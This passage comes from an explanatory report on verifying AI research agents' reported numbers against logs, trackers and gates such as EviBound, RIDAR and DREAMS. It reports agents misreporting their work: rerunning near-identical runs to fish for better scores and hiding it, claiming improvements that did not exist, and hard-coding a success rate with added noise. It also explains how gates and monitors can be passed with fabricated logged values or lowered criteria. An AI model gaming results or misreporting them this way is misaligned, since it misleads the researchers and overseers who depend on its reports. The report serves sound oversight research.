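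That 98% pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because the program allows a 5% relative difference. For a reported accuracy of 76.2%, it would accept anything from 72.4% to 80.0%, which includes every logged value from runs A, B and C. The program also compares only the numbers, so a claim about the proposed method would pass even if the agent had taken both the number and the line reference from the baseline.

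Yin, Du and colleagues propose a more complete record in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026). Each claim would be a separate object with its own ID, linked to the experiment log and to the exact row and value that support it. A verifier would add its verdict to the same record, and a reviewer could list every claim whose number differs from its evidence. Yin and colleagues do not report testing this design on real papers.

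An agent can use the tracker's run IDs and metric names to link each number it reports to a logged value, but it can still cite the wrong run. Suppose it reports the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the proposed method's result and gives the baseline's run ID. The number matches the log exactly, so the checker also has to read that run's settings or code version to check whether it used the proposed method.

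## Which contradictions do metric checks reveal that file checks miss?

A file check misses false numbers when the experiment's files are intact, because the results file opens and the saved model loads whether the report is right or wrong. The contradictions it misses fall into eight classes. Reading a results file reveals some of them, but others show up only in an experiment tracker or an equally complete log.

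The examples from *FabScore* and from Alfaqeeh and colleagues come from results files and text logs. Those from Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, come from the agents' transcripts. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* lists failures that developers saw in DREAMS, an agent system that runs materials simulations. None of these sources used a tracker's database, so the second column describes how the same error would look in one.

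| Contradiction | Sign in the tracker | What a file check sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value conflicts with the log | No logged value of the metric gives the reported number | A results file that opens | About 10 points reported, 2.2 in a results file |
| The run crashed or stopped early | A status such as "crashed", or a history that ends too soon | Files saved before the crash | Hypothetical: run A stops after epoch 3 |
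| Fewer epochs or seeds than claimed | A lower last step, or fewer runs | A full set of files | 400 epochs reported, 320 in the logs |
| The best value presented as final | The number equals the highest value, but the last one is lower | A saved model and a results file | Hypothetical: run A's 77.1% |
| A number from the wrong run or statistic | The number belongs to another run ID or metric name | Files from both runs | A standard deviation reported as an error |
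| An old value kept after a new run | A later run of the same experiment has a different value | A results file, possibly the old one | DREAMS, without figures |
| A promised metric never logged | No history for that metric | All required files, unless the metric has its own | Hypothetical: run A's test accuracy |
| One result chosen from many runs | Near-identical runs that the report leaves out | The chosen run's files | Two agents in Owen and Bye's evaluation |

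### What a tracker adds to a results file

Comparing a results file with the report is already a metric check, because the experiment code wrote the numbers in the file. But a results file often holds just one number per metric.

A tracker's metric history distinguishes the last value from the best one and shows how many epochs ran. The run's status shows whether it ended normally, and its timestamps show which of two results is newer. The list of other runs in the project shows any that the agent left out. A detailed text log can contain much of this too, so the choice of software matters less than how much the code records.

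### A value that conflicts with the record

*FabScore*'s clearest example is a paper by the research system FARS. A table in the FARS paper lists an improvement of "~10pp" (about ten percentage points) in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that a method correctly identifies. The experiment's `RESULTS.json` file lists 2.2 points for the same configuration, so the improvement in the paper is about 4.5 times the recorded one.

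A file check would have passed, since `RESULTS.json` existed and opened. The "~" makes the claim vague, but 2.2 is too low even if "about 10" means anything from 5 to 15. The checking agent also found no results file in the repository that supported a value of about 10 points for any encryptor in the study, so a simple mix-up between rows of the table is unlikely.

FARS was the most accurate of *FabScore*'s five sources, so a low error rate evidently doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are small.

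### Less work than the report claims

Training scripts often save the model and rewrite the results file after every epoch. If run A had crashed after epoch 3, its folder could still contain a model, a text log and a results file with the value 0.771. The tracker would show that the run crashed after logging three of the five values its settings called for.

EviBound's status test would catch this crash, but it could still accept a run whose script caught the error and exited normally. An experiment that never started has no status or history, so the checker needs the original plan to detect that it is missing. Claude Fable 5's script didn't have that plan when it reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

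A run can also finish normally after less training than the report claims. In the case that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite, a paper claimed 400 epochs but the logs showed 320, which is 20% fewer. Every accuracy reported in such a paper could still match the log exactly.

In a tracker, the last logged step would indicate whether a run reached the claimed 400 epochs, but the checker has to know what a step counts. A 400-epoch run ends at step 399 if the code numbers epochs from zero, or near step 40,000 if it counts batches and each epoch has 100. A shorter run can also have an innocent explanation, since many scripts use early stopping, which ends training when the validation score no longer improves. It would then be accurate to report "up to 400 epochs", but not "400 epochs".

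In the other documented case, a paper claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. How much this matters depends on why the tenth is missing. If results vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as in the running example, leaving out the worst of ten runs raises the mean by only about 0.1 points on average. But if nine seeds reach 76% and the tenth fails at 10%, leaving out the failure raises the mean from 69.4% to 76%.

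A tracker might show nine runs, or ten runs, one of which failed. It might also show ten finished runs, two of which used the same seed, so the checker should compare seeds as well as count runs.

Some false descriptions of an experiment don't involve a metric. The benchmark judge found a paper that claimed an "identical schedule" across conditions when the records showed different schedules. The run settings in a tracker could reveal this. Another paper described a model term that the final simulation never applied, and finding that error requires reading the code.

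Criteria about what work the agent had done failed 26% of the time, and criteria about disclosing what it had held fixed failed 32% of the time. Criteria about number traceability failed only somewhat more often, at 38%, so a checker that compares only metrics will miss a large share of the problems.

### A real number in the wrong place

Some scripts save the best score so far under a plain name such as `accuracy`, so a report can give the best accuracy as the "final" one and still match the results file. If run A's file and report both gave 77.1%, only the tracker's history would show that training ended at 76.2%.

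The tracker's timestamps can also help show whether the model that scored 77.1% still exists. If the only saved model dates from the end of epoch 5, it is a different one, with 76.2% accuracy.

Searching only for the value also misses most misattributed numbers. For example, one paper in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample reported a standard deviation as an error. A lookup by run ID and metric name would return a different number if the code logged the error and its standard deviation under separate names.

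That lookup fails if the agent cites the wrong source, so DREAMS also checks whether the source makes sense. The agent must cite the tool result that produced each number it reports. For the settings that most affect the answer, a program confirms that the cited source exists and contains the same value, and then a language model judges whether the source is appropriate. During development, this judge caught a value that the agent had traced to a simulation's input file instead of the output file containing the computed result.

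The developers tested the judge on 145 cases, 62 legitimate and 83 deliberately faked. Some of the fakes used a setting from an unrelated calculation. The developers tried five models as the judge, and each approved between 1 and 7 fakes and flagged between 1 and 10 legitimate cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved the fewest fakes but flagged the most legitimate cases. These are good results, but error rates may be higher on new reports because the developers wrote the test cases and used them to tune the judge.

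A correct number can also become outdated after the agent writes it down. Suppose an agent puts 76.2% in its draft, finds a bug, reruns the experiment and forgets to update the draft. If the old results file is still there, it will match the draft. The DREAMS developers list such stale results among the recurring failures of an early version, but don't say how often they occurred.

A tracker would show a later run with the same purpose and a different value. That alone doesn't prove the first value is out of date, since the second run might be a repeat with a new seed. The checker needs evidence of why the agent reran the experiment, such as a changed code version or a note in the run's description. DREAMS records which earlier results each new result came from. If a result turns out to be wrong, a program can follow these links to everything that depends on it.

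Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no relationship between how long an agent worked and whether its submission passed the integrity gate, after accounting for which agent did the work and which problem it had. Before that adjustment, submissions that passed took a median of 2.3 hours, and those that failed took 9.2. The team did not count stale values separately, so these results don't show whether stale values are more common in long projects, where an agent has more drafts and results to keep track of.

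### A promised metric that the run never logged

Suppose the task asks for run A's test accuracy, but the code logs only validation accuracy. All the required files can still exist. If the report gives a test accuracy, a lookup in the tracker returns no history for that metric, and the verdict is "missing evidence".

An agent could also leave the test accuracy out of its report. A checker that starts from the reported numbers will miss this, since there is no claim to look up. To catch the omission, it has to start from the list of promised metrics and look for each one in both the tracker and the report. DREAMS takes this approach by having a supervising agent name the required results in advance, so the agent writing the report can't drop an inconvenient one unnoticed.

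### One result chosen from many runs

In the last class of contradictions, every reported number can be correct. The best-documented case is InnovationEval, an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI. It tests whether an AI agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agent has never seen. The first version used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

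Owen and Bye describe the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to beat a strong existing method without internet access. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method slowed training, and when training times were similar, the part of the method that counted achieved only 15%. In its write-up, Claude Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its technique gave none.

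Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both inflated their scores by repeating near-identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who discuss the same evaluation, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset. In the transcripts, both agents recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Claude Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol's omitted them.

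Choosing the best score separately for each dataset inflates the average more than choosing the single best run. Suppose an agent repeats a useless method ten times on four datasets, and each score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The run with the best average will be about 0.5 points above the true mean. If the agent instead combines the best score on each dataset, the average will be about 1.1 points too high and may be higher than any single run achieved.

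If an agent reports only selected runs, a file check would still find their models and results, and the reported scores would still match the log. The sign of this selection in a tracker is a group of runs with almost the same settings, most of which don't appear in the report. To find such groups, a checker can compare settings while ignoring the seed, then compare each group's mean with the reported score. A large group is a reason to look at the write-up, but it isn't evidence of misconduct in itself, because repeating an experiment is good practice if the report includes all the results.

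This check works only if the agent logged the reruns. The cluster's own usage records are a useful cross-check, because the agent usually can't edit them. If an agent used 3,000 GPU-hours and the runs in the tracker account for 1,200, the checker should ask about the other 1,800.

It is unclear how common the practice is. Owen and Bye found it in both agents they tested, but only on a single task with a score to beat, which may have encouraged it. *Into the Unknown* reports that agents failed criteria on selective reporting only 5% of the time, but that benchmark had different tasks, and its judge could easily have overlooked a rerun that the agent's paper never mentioned.

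The agents also exaggerated how original their methods were, which comparing numbers cannot reveal. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested later, got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but its write-up did not mention SDPO.

### Three checks on the running example

Each row of the illustrative table below changes the running example in one way and applies three checks: whether a results file exists, whether its contents match the report, and whether the tracker log matches the report.

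| Claim in the report | What happened | File exists? | File contents agree? | Tracker agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A's final accuracy was 94.3% | Run A ended at 76.2% | Yes | No | No, the last value is 0.762 |
| Run A's final accuracy was 77.1% | Run A crashed after epoch 3, and the file has 0.771 | Yes | Yes | No, the status is "crashed" |
| The mean over three seeds was 75.5% | Only runs A and B took place, and the file has their mean | Yes | Yes | No, there are two runs |
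| Run A's final accuracy was 77.1% | Run A finished, and the file has its best value | Yes | Yes | No, the last value is 0.762 |
| Run B's final accuracy was 76.2% | The agent copied run A's value | Yes | Only if the checker opens run A's file | No, run B ended at 0.748 |
| Accuracy after the bug fix was 76.2% | The repeat ended at 73.9%, but the old file remains | Yes | Yes | No, the later run has 0.739 |
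| Run A's test accuracy was 76.2% | The code measured only validation accuracy, and the file calls it "accuracy" | Yes | Yes | No, there is no test metric |
| The method reached 76.2% | The agent ran A, B and C and reported the best | Yes | Yes | Yes for run A, but B and C are lower |

The file check passes all eight claims. In the third row, the mean of runs A and B happens to equal the mean of all three runs in the original example, so only the count of runs shows that the claim is false.

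The results files in this example are deliberately minimal. If they also recorded the number of epochs, the seeds and the full name of each metric, file checks would catch several more of these errors without a tracker. Catching the error in the last row would still require a list of the other runs.

### What metric checks overlook

Metric checks also have gaps, because they don't detect missing or unreadable output. Run A could log all five accuracies correctly and then run out of disk space while saving the model. The report's 76.2% would match the tracker, but nobody could use the model or recompute its score. A metric check would also miss a corrupted prediction file or a blank plot. A file check finds these problems if it tries to load each file instead of only looking for its name.

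*Into the Unknown* suggests that a submission with accurate reporting is still very likely to be incomplete. Its judge assessed integrity first, then whether the agent had delivered everything the task required. Of the 540 judgments (four for each submission), 450 were integrity failures. Of the remaining 90, 86 were verdicts of incomplete. The 86 is not a count of missing files, because completeness covers more than whether files exist.

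Missing material also limits the metric check. *FabScore* could not settle some claims because there wasn't enough code, and others because they required experiments too long for the checking agent to run. Since a file check takes almost no effort, it makes sense to run it first and ask for missing records before comparing any numbers.

### How many more errors does a metric check find?

A study could directly measure what file checks miss by applying both checks to the same reports and counting the errors that only the metric check found. Neither *FabScore* nor Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this, but their results give a rough idea of the answer.

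The first estimate comes from the 2.5% of claims in *FabScore* that conflicted with a stored log or results file. The checking agent could only have found a conflict if the record existed and was readable, so a file check on that record would have passed. This implies at least 25 errors per 1,000 claims that a file check would miss. About six more claims were mathematically impossible, which a careful reader might notice without any log.

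*Into the Unknown* provides a second estimate, based on nine agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's reported numbers that appeared in none of its result files. The average share ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A file check would flag none of these numbers, although some may be correct values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved.

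Even so, this estimate covers only a small part of what a metric check can find, because most unsupported numbers appear somewhere in the files. Most of the benefit comes from looking up each number in the right place, which is easier in a tracker if the report gives run IDs.

Both estimates rely on files and text logs, so they can't show which contradictions a results file would reveal and which only a tracker would. At *FabScore*'s rate, a study would need to check about 4,000 claims from more than 80 papers to find 100 contradictions to classify. It would have to count undisclosed reruns separately, by report, because each number in a report that omits reruns can be correct.

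## What happens when results must pass the check before they are reported?

Requiring an agent's results to pass a metric check before they are reported should prevent some wrong numbers from being reported, but nobody has measured how many. Existing systems either don't compare the report with the log or add that comparison along with many other changes. The closest thing to a controlled test was of a monitor that gives agents feedback while they work. The monitor reduced total integrity violations by 37%, but many of those violations had nothing to do with metrics.

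### EviBound's two gates

A gate is a check that a result has to pass before it can move to the next step. EviBound, the system by Chen that checks results against MLflow, has one gate before the experiment and one after it:

1. Planning agents write a task with an evidence contract, which lists the run ID, metrics, artifacts and final status that would prove the task succeeded.
2. At the approval gate, three agents review the contract and reject it if it is incomplete or contains placeholders. All three must approve with a confidence of at least 0.7.
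3. The code runs in an isolated environment and logs to MLflow.
4. At the verification gate, a program checks the run ID, status and artifacts in MLflow and, if the contract lists required metrics, their permitted ranges.
5. Results that pass go into the report. The others go back for repair, with at most two attempts at each stage.

The approval gate depends on the judgment of language models, but the verification gate is ordinary code, so anyone with access to the same MLflow records can repeat the check.

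### The eight-task comparison

Chen compared three systems on eight small tasks, such as training an image model or exporting a plot. Each task took two to eight minutes. All three systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attempted each task once.

| System | Gates | Tasks verified | "Hallucination" rate | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | None | 0 of 8 | 100% | 24 minutes |
| Baseline B | Verification only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 25% | 28 minutes |
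| EviBound | Approval and verification | 7 of 8 | 0% | 26 minutes |

Chen defines a hallucination as a task that a system marks as a verified success even though the evidence for it fails validation. Chen concludes from the three rates that both gates are necessary, but each rate is weaker evidence for this than it first appears.

Baseline A had no enforced contract, and logging to MLflow was optional. A task counted as hallucinated if MLflow held no evidence for it, even if the agent had done the work properly but not logged it. The 100% hallucination rate therefore partly measures whether the agent used MLflow.

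Baseline B's 25% hallucination rate comes from two tasks. In one, the code logged only five of the eight promised metrics. In the other, the contract contained a placeholder instead of a run ID, and the agent did not log its output files. Chen's case studies explain that the verification gate blocked both tasks. Neither was marked as a verified success, so under the paper's definition Baseline B's hallucination rate should be 0%, the same as EviBound's.

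The approval gate may still have helped agents finish more tasks, but the paper's tables give different counts for Baseline B. The summary table lists five verified tasks, and according to the text, another failed with a runtime error. The task-by-task table lists six verified tasks and no such failure. It also shows that Baseline B completed a plotting task that EviBound's approval gate blocked because the contract contained placeholders. Based on the task-by-task table, the approval gate helped agents finish two tasks and prevented them from finishing one.

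One of the two rescues also made the task easier. When the reviewing agents noticed that the training code didn't produce three of the eight metrics in the contract, the system removed those three from the contract, and the result passed. If the missing metrics mattered, the system should have extended the training code to produce them.

Chen's evaluation method nearly guaranteed EviBound's 0%. The evaluation looks up the same run, status and artifacts as the gate, so a result that passes one will almost always pass the other. The evaluation protocol also requires metrics to match but gives no rule for comparing them. According to the paper's appendix, the checks for the eight tasks mainly concern files and run IDs. One task needs a readable JSON file, another a plot, and a third a file with fields named "result", "confidence" and "timestamp". None of them specifies an accuracy or a loss.

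It isn't clear what some of the tasks were. The paper gives three different descriptions of task T03: loading a set of captioned photos, training on handwritten digits, and recovering from an import error.

Chen argues that one attempt per task is enough because a run ID either exists or doesn't. The lookup has only those two outcomes, but an agent may behave differently on a second attempt. Even if the eight tasks were a random sample, zero failures in eight would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 37%.

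The 8.3% time overhead comes from comparing EviBound's 26 minutes with Baseline A's 24. But EviBound ran the code for only seven of the eight tasks because it blocked the other one. Per executed task, EviBound took 3.7 minutes and Baseline A took 3.0, a difference of 24%. The paper also attributes 55% of EviBound's time to approval, verification and retries, which is hard to reconcile with an overhead of 8.3%.

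The checks would add relatively little time to long training jobs, because looking up a run's status takes about as long for a ten-hour run as for a ten-minute one. Retries could add much more time, since some of them repeat the whole job.

### EviBound doesn't read the report

The verification gate receives the contract but not the report, so it can't detect a wrong number in the report. The next table applies the gate's range test and a metric check to the running example, in which run A ended with a logged accuracy of 0.762.

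| Reported accuracy | Permitted range | Range test | Metric check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.3% | 0.70 to 1 | Pass | Fail |
| 76.2% | 0.70 to 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 76.2% | 0.80 to 1 | Fail | Pass |
| 94.3% | 0.80 to 1 | Fail | Fail |

EviBound would let the false number in the first row through. The truthful report of a weak result in the third row would fail, because the range is an acceptance threshold, not a tolerance. An accurate number like this should still reach the report, with a note that it missed the threshold.

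The range test may not always run, either. In the published algorithm, it runs only if the contract has a field called `required_metrics`, but the sample contract calls the field `metrics`. If the real code matches the published algorithm, the test would not run on a contract written like the sample.

A proper comparison would not be hard to add. EviBound already stores the run ID and logged metrics of each verified task in its Claims Ledger file. A program could copy the numbers from this file into the report, or the gate could take the report's claims as a second input and compare each one with the log. The gate would also have to handle several runs at once, because EviBound verifies one run at a time and checking a mean over three seeds requires three runs.

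### Feedback while the agent works

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested a check that reads the report. It uses an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and outputs, rather than a tracker's database. RIDAR looks for 14 types of violation, from wrong citations to tuning a method on test data.

The most relevant type is "scientific reporting manipulation", in which the report misdescribes work that the agent really did. Despite the name, it also covers honest mistakes. One of RIDAR's questions is whether each number is the quantity it is labeled as and comes from the right metric, data split and run, which amounts to a metric check.

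RIDAR has one version for finished work and one for work in progress. In the version for finished work, a language model reads the trajectory piece by piece and flags possible violations. A second model checks each one and searches for violations the first missed. An ordinary program confirms that the cited lines exist and that certain numbers appear in them exactly.

Siow and colleagues compared this detector with the judgments of 17 experts on 60 trajectories. Its precision (*P*) was 87.1% and its recall (*R*) was 83.3%. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

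F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 85.2%

On 300 other trajectories from six combinations of agent software and model, the detector flagged 3,964 violations, about 13 per trajectory. Only one trajectory had none. Reporting manipulation was the most common type, with 1,541 cases (39%).

In one of these cases, an agent built an image classifier by combining several models. To test whether its choice of models was stable, it repeated the selection on 40 random resamples of the data. It reported that the chosen core models appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, but only one did, appearing in 38. Two others appeared in 25 and 22, and the agent had added a fourth later without repeating the test. Because the 90% figure was accurate for one model, a check that only searched for the number could have passed the claim.

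The violation count is high partly by design. To observe violations, the researchers left the answers to some test questions where the agents could access them and did not enforce the stated time limits. They also told the detector to count minor problems and problems that the agent had disclosed.

The version for work in progress uses one model, which reads the trajectory as it grows. When the model finds a violation, a supervising program sends feedback to the agent at the next opportunity. If the agent tries to finish, the program keeps the session open until the model has reviewed the remaining steps and the final report. The agent can then fix any problems, and the review repeats until it reaches a limit on time or rounds.

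Siow and colleagues tested this requirement on 20 tasks with three agents and compared each of the 60 new trajectories with an earlier one for the same task and agent. The average number of violations left at the end of a trajectory fell from 14.9 to 9.4. The total fell by 328, and reporting manipulation and two types of citation error accounted for 198 of that drop. The paper doesn't count wrong metrics separately, so the effect on them is unknown.

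The true improvement may be smaller than 37%, because the researchers measured it with their own detector, whose first stage used the same model and list of questions as the monitor that gave feedback. An agent that follows the feedback therefore fixes the problems the detector is most likely to count, and neither group's total includes errors that both the monitor and the detector miss. Having experts read the reports from both groups would give a more reliable estimate.

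In eight of the 60 pairs, the trajectory with feedback had more violations than the one without. These eight trajectories ended with 67 violations. The monitor had missed 85% of them, and for another 10%, the time limit expired before the feedback arrived. Only 4.5% remained because the agent's repair was incomplete. This suggests that agents usually fix the violations they are told about, and that better detection would help most. The live monitor works without a second model, and when Siow and colleagues removed the second model from their detector for finished work, its F1 was only 59.2%.

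RIDAR lets an agent finish its report with known violations once the limits run out. If the agent had to clear every finding, it might remove correct statements to get its report through, because some findings are false alarms. At a precision of 87%, a report with nine remaining findings would have about one false alarm on average.

### Taking reported numbers from stored results

Another approach is to have a program insert the numbers so that the language model doesn't type them. The agent could write "run A, validation accuracy, last value" in its draft, and the program would replace this with 76.2%. That would prevent copying and rounding errors, although the agent could still name the wrong run or metric.

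*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent whose records come close to this. They include a single program that regenerates all reported numbers, tables and figures without calling a language model. A reviewer can run it and compare the output with the paper. The agent must also save its plans before running the experiments that use them.

The University of Michigan's DREAMS requires a source for every reported number, and only a tool call, such as running a simulation, can create a result that the agent is allowed to cite. DREAMS stores each result with the tool's settings and the agent's reasons for choosing them. To do arithmetic or read a value from an output file, the agent must use a tool that compares the value with a quoted piece of evidence.

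In one run, the language model that judges whether the cited sources make sense used about 516,000 of the 4.99 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), or 10%. The developers say the system is still in development and have published no error rate for finished reports.

A gate that checks every number in a report can block a correct report even if its error rate per number is small. The most balanced judge the developers tested, Claude Fable 5, wrongly flagged one of 62 legitimate cases. If it had the same false-alarm rate on real reports and its errors were independent, a report with 50 correct numbers would have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. A usable gate therefore needs a quick way to appeal flagged numbers.

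*ScientistOne* describes a system that checks the reported score against the recorded one before writing the paper. It tags the claims in an outline with their sources, and a program confirms that each source exists and that the main score matches the best run's score. The writing agents then receive the verified numbers but can still introduce errors, so a second check compares the finished draft with the sources. Another model rewrites or removes claims that fail, and the system releases the paper only when no serious violations remain.

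ScientistOne's developers re-ran the submitted code on the official evaluator and reproduced the reported score in all 12 of the ScientistOne papers they checked, compared with five of 12 for AI Scientist-v2. The gate may explain only part of this difference, because the systems differ in many other ways and the same developers designed the audit. ScientistOne's final papers also omit the source tags, which makes it harder for readers to repeat the check.

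### Why is FARS's error rate so low?

FARS, the research system that did best in *FabScore*'s audit, has a similar design. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a control program that splits each study into separate experiments and has an agent run them one at a time. The results go to a fixed location, and the system saves a permanent copy as soon as each task ends.

An analysis agent then prepares a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments and files that support it. A different agent writes the paper only after the blueprint is ready. Scripts draw the data plots from the saved results, and the system checks the numbers in the draft against the source files. Tang and colleagues don't say what tolerance this check uses or how it finds the right value. The system uses files as evidence, not a tracker's database.

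The number check may be one reason why *FabScore* found wrong results in only 0.4% of FARS's claims, but several other differences from the other sources could also explain the low rate:

- FARS is newer than the other sources. *FabScore* doesn't know which language models it used, so they may simply have been better.
- FARS accepts negative results. An agent that can publish "the method didn't work" has less reason to invent an improvement.
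- Its agents had a cluster of 160 GPUs, preinstalled software and ready-made datasets. Failed experiments are a known cause of invented results, and these resources should make failures rarer.
- It aims for short papers about one narrow hypothesis, which are easier to write accurately.

Despite their short format, the FARS papers in the audit had about 45 claims each, compared with 42 for AI Scientist and 18 for MLR-Agent. To isolate the effect of the number check, someone would have to run FARS with and without it on the same projects, which neither Tang and colleagues nor *FabScore* did.

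Human reviewers found problems in a larger share of FARS's papers than *FabScore* did. Volunteers recruited by Tang and colleagues reviewed 140 of the 166 papers from FARS's first public deployment, with access to the code, logs and raw results. They flagged integrity problems in 39 papers (27.9%), whereas *FabScore* found a fabrication in three of 30 (10%).

The reviewers looked for more types of problem, including invented citations and unfair comparisons. The *FabScore* sample is also so small that the true share could be from about 2% to 27%. But some of the reviewers' complaints were about numbers. A language model sorted the 282 reviews by topic and classified 37 (13%) as describing internal contradictions, such as different numbers in the abstract and the tables. It classified 21, which may include some of the same reviews, as mentioning made-up experimental results. Some wrong numbers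 apparently reached the final papers despite a number check in the writing stage.

### Some records are easier to check than others

A gate also depends on whether the checker can find the relevant evidence. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested this with the records of three AI systems that had worked on the same task, classifying variable stars. The records were not from an experiment tracker, and each system organized them differently:

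| System | Form of the records |
|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent, the team's own system | A checkpoint for every step, with the question, a report on the result and a copy of the code |
| Kosmos, an AI research system | 50 separate bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files |
| A general coding agent | One large folder of logs, code, data and figures |

The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They then asked an AI auditor to find the false claims by searching the records. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

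GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 when auditing DiscoveryAgent's records, about what an auditor would get by missing one false claim and wrongly flagging one true claim. Scores were lower for the other two systems, and the gap was larger with weaker auditors.

The auditors often missed errors because the evidence in the records was hard to find. In Kosmos's records, a summary of the data pointed to another file with the true coverage of one type of measurement, 44.3%. The altered report gave 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. In the coding agent's records, several summaries mixed scores from different versions of a model, and two of nine audits missed inflated scores as a result. All three auditors also missed that the altered report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose the model and to evaluate it. The evidence for that warning was spread over several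 experiments.

Auditors who saw only the altered reports had low F1 scores, between 0.14 and 0.32. Flagging all 50 claims as false would have scored 0.67, so these auditors must have missed most of the false ones. A check based only on the report would therefore let most such errors through.

The experiment can't prove that the structure of the records caused the differences. The three systems had done different work and made different claims, although the advantage remained when Queen and colleagues accounted for the type and difficulty of the altered claims. They also tested only one task, and DiscoveryAgent is their own system. But the errors the auditors missed fit the explanation well. A tracker might help for the same reason, since it keeps each run's metrics separate.

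A small study with people suggests the same thing. Eight reviewers had one hour to find errors that the researchers had planted in a paper written from DiscoveryAgent's records. Four of them had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the full records and an AI auditor to search them, and found an average of 3.5 each. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from the records and how much from the auditor.

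### What should happen after a failed check?

The right response to a failed check depends on its cause. If the log is correct and the agent copied the wrong number, a program can insert the right one. Other failures need more care, because the easiest way to pass the check may be to change the evidence or the standard.

When a metric is out of range, EviBound revises the contract on the assumption that the criteria were too strict or wrongly specified, but the result may simply be bad. If the agents lower the required accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75, run A's accuracy of 0.762 counts as a verified success. Chen also plans to have the system adjust the criteria in advance for tasks that often fail, which could lower the standard where agents struggle most.

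If a run ID or an artifact is missing, EviBound prompts the agents to regenerate the evidence. This is harmless when the file exists and the agent forgot to upload it. But if the agent never did the work, the prompt could encourage it to invent something, as happened when an AI reviewer asked Jr. AI Scientist for more ablation studies. Missing results should come from a new run with its own ID, so that nobody mistakes them for the original ones.

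ScientistOne removes claims that it can't support. This is sensible for unfounded boasts, but it risks leaving unfavorable results out of the report. DREAMS reduces this risk by naming in advance which results the report must include.

A reported score can match the log and still be meaningless because the experiment was flawed. An AI auditor checking DiscoveryAgent's records found that the system had downloaded test data for a protein-prediction task, although its instructions forbade this. Because the system had saved a checkpoint after every round, Queen and colleagues could go back to the end of round 5, block access to the data and repeat the work from there.

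## What if the logged value itself is wrong?

The metric check only tests whether the report matches the log, so it passes if the experiment code logs a wrong number and the report repeats it. A tracker stores whatever the code sends, and the agent often wrote that code.

Wrong logged values may be more common than mismatches between the report and the log. In *FabScore*'s audit, 44.6% of the 1,174 cases of experiment fabrication involved code that simulated or hard-coded part of the experiment. That is about 524 claims, compared with 177 that conflicted with a stored record. Some of the 524 may also conflict with a record, since each claim gets only one verdict. But a metric check would probably miss many of them, because code can log made-up numbers.

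Even when the check finds a mismatch, the logged value may still be wrong. In 18 of the 144 cases that *FabScore*'s human reviewers examined, the checking agent attributed the error to the reported result, but the reviewers decided the experiment was at fault. In such cases, using the logged number instead of the reported one could just replace one wrong number with another.

### What a run ID proves

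A script can't get a genuine run ID without logging to MLflow, which is why Chen describes EviBound's verification as tamper-resistant. But a few lines of code can log a value that was never measured. In the running example, a script could open a run, log 0.943 as the validation accuracy, upload an untrained model under the required file name and exit normally. MLflow would issue a genuine run ID and mark the run as "finished". EviBound's gate would accept the run, and a report of 94.3% would pass a metric check.

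The logged record in Chen's setup can also be changed later. MLflow kept its data in local files, which any program with write access to the folder can edit. When EviBound has agents regenerate missing evidence, they can also recreate the run ID, so a run can be newer than the experiment it is supposed to document.

### Submission 220

*FabScore* gives an example of a number that nobody measured. It comes from a paper that *FabScore* identifies only as Submission 220 to the Agents4Science conference. The method's name, the reported value and the section numbering match those in *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025). In that paper's main task, an AI and a simulated human exchange messages to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. The AI sees only the squares around it, while the simulated human sees the whole map.

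The paper reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% and defines it as the share of episodes that reach the goal within the step limit:

success rate = (number of successful episodes) / (number of episodes)

According to *FabScore*, the evaluation script did not count episodes. It started from a fixed value of 0.85 and added random noise from a normal distribution:

success rate = 0.85 + random noise

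If the noise averages zero, the result will be close to 85% regardless of how well the method works. The noise also makes the number more believable because it resembles ordinary variation between seeds.

Li and Song state that human researchers reviewed and validated all the code, and that the project used experiment tracking. If the script sent its output to a tracker, the logged value would match the paper. Rerunning the script would also give about 85%. It would work better to recompute the value by loading the trained models, playing new episodes and counting the successes.

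*FabScore*'s evidence is the code in the repository, not a tracker's database. Submission 220 was also not among the 30 papers that human reviewers checked, although the team chose it as one of three examples of the main causes of fabrication.

One warning sign in the paper is visible without running any code. The paper tests 15 variants of the method, with success rates of only 3.1% to 15.6%. It describes five seeds with 100 episodes each, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.2%. None of them is, but all 15 are multiples of 1/32, which would fit a test of 32 episodes. The GRIM test uses the same reasoning. The mismatch suggests that the description of the variants is wrong, but it isn't direct evidence about the 85.5%.

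### Accurate measurements of the wrong experiment

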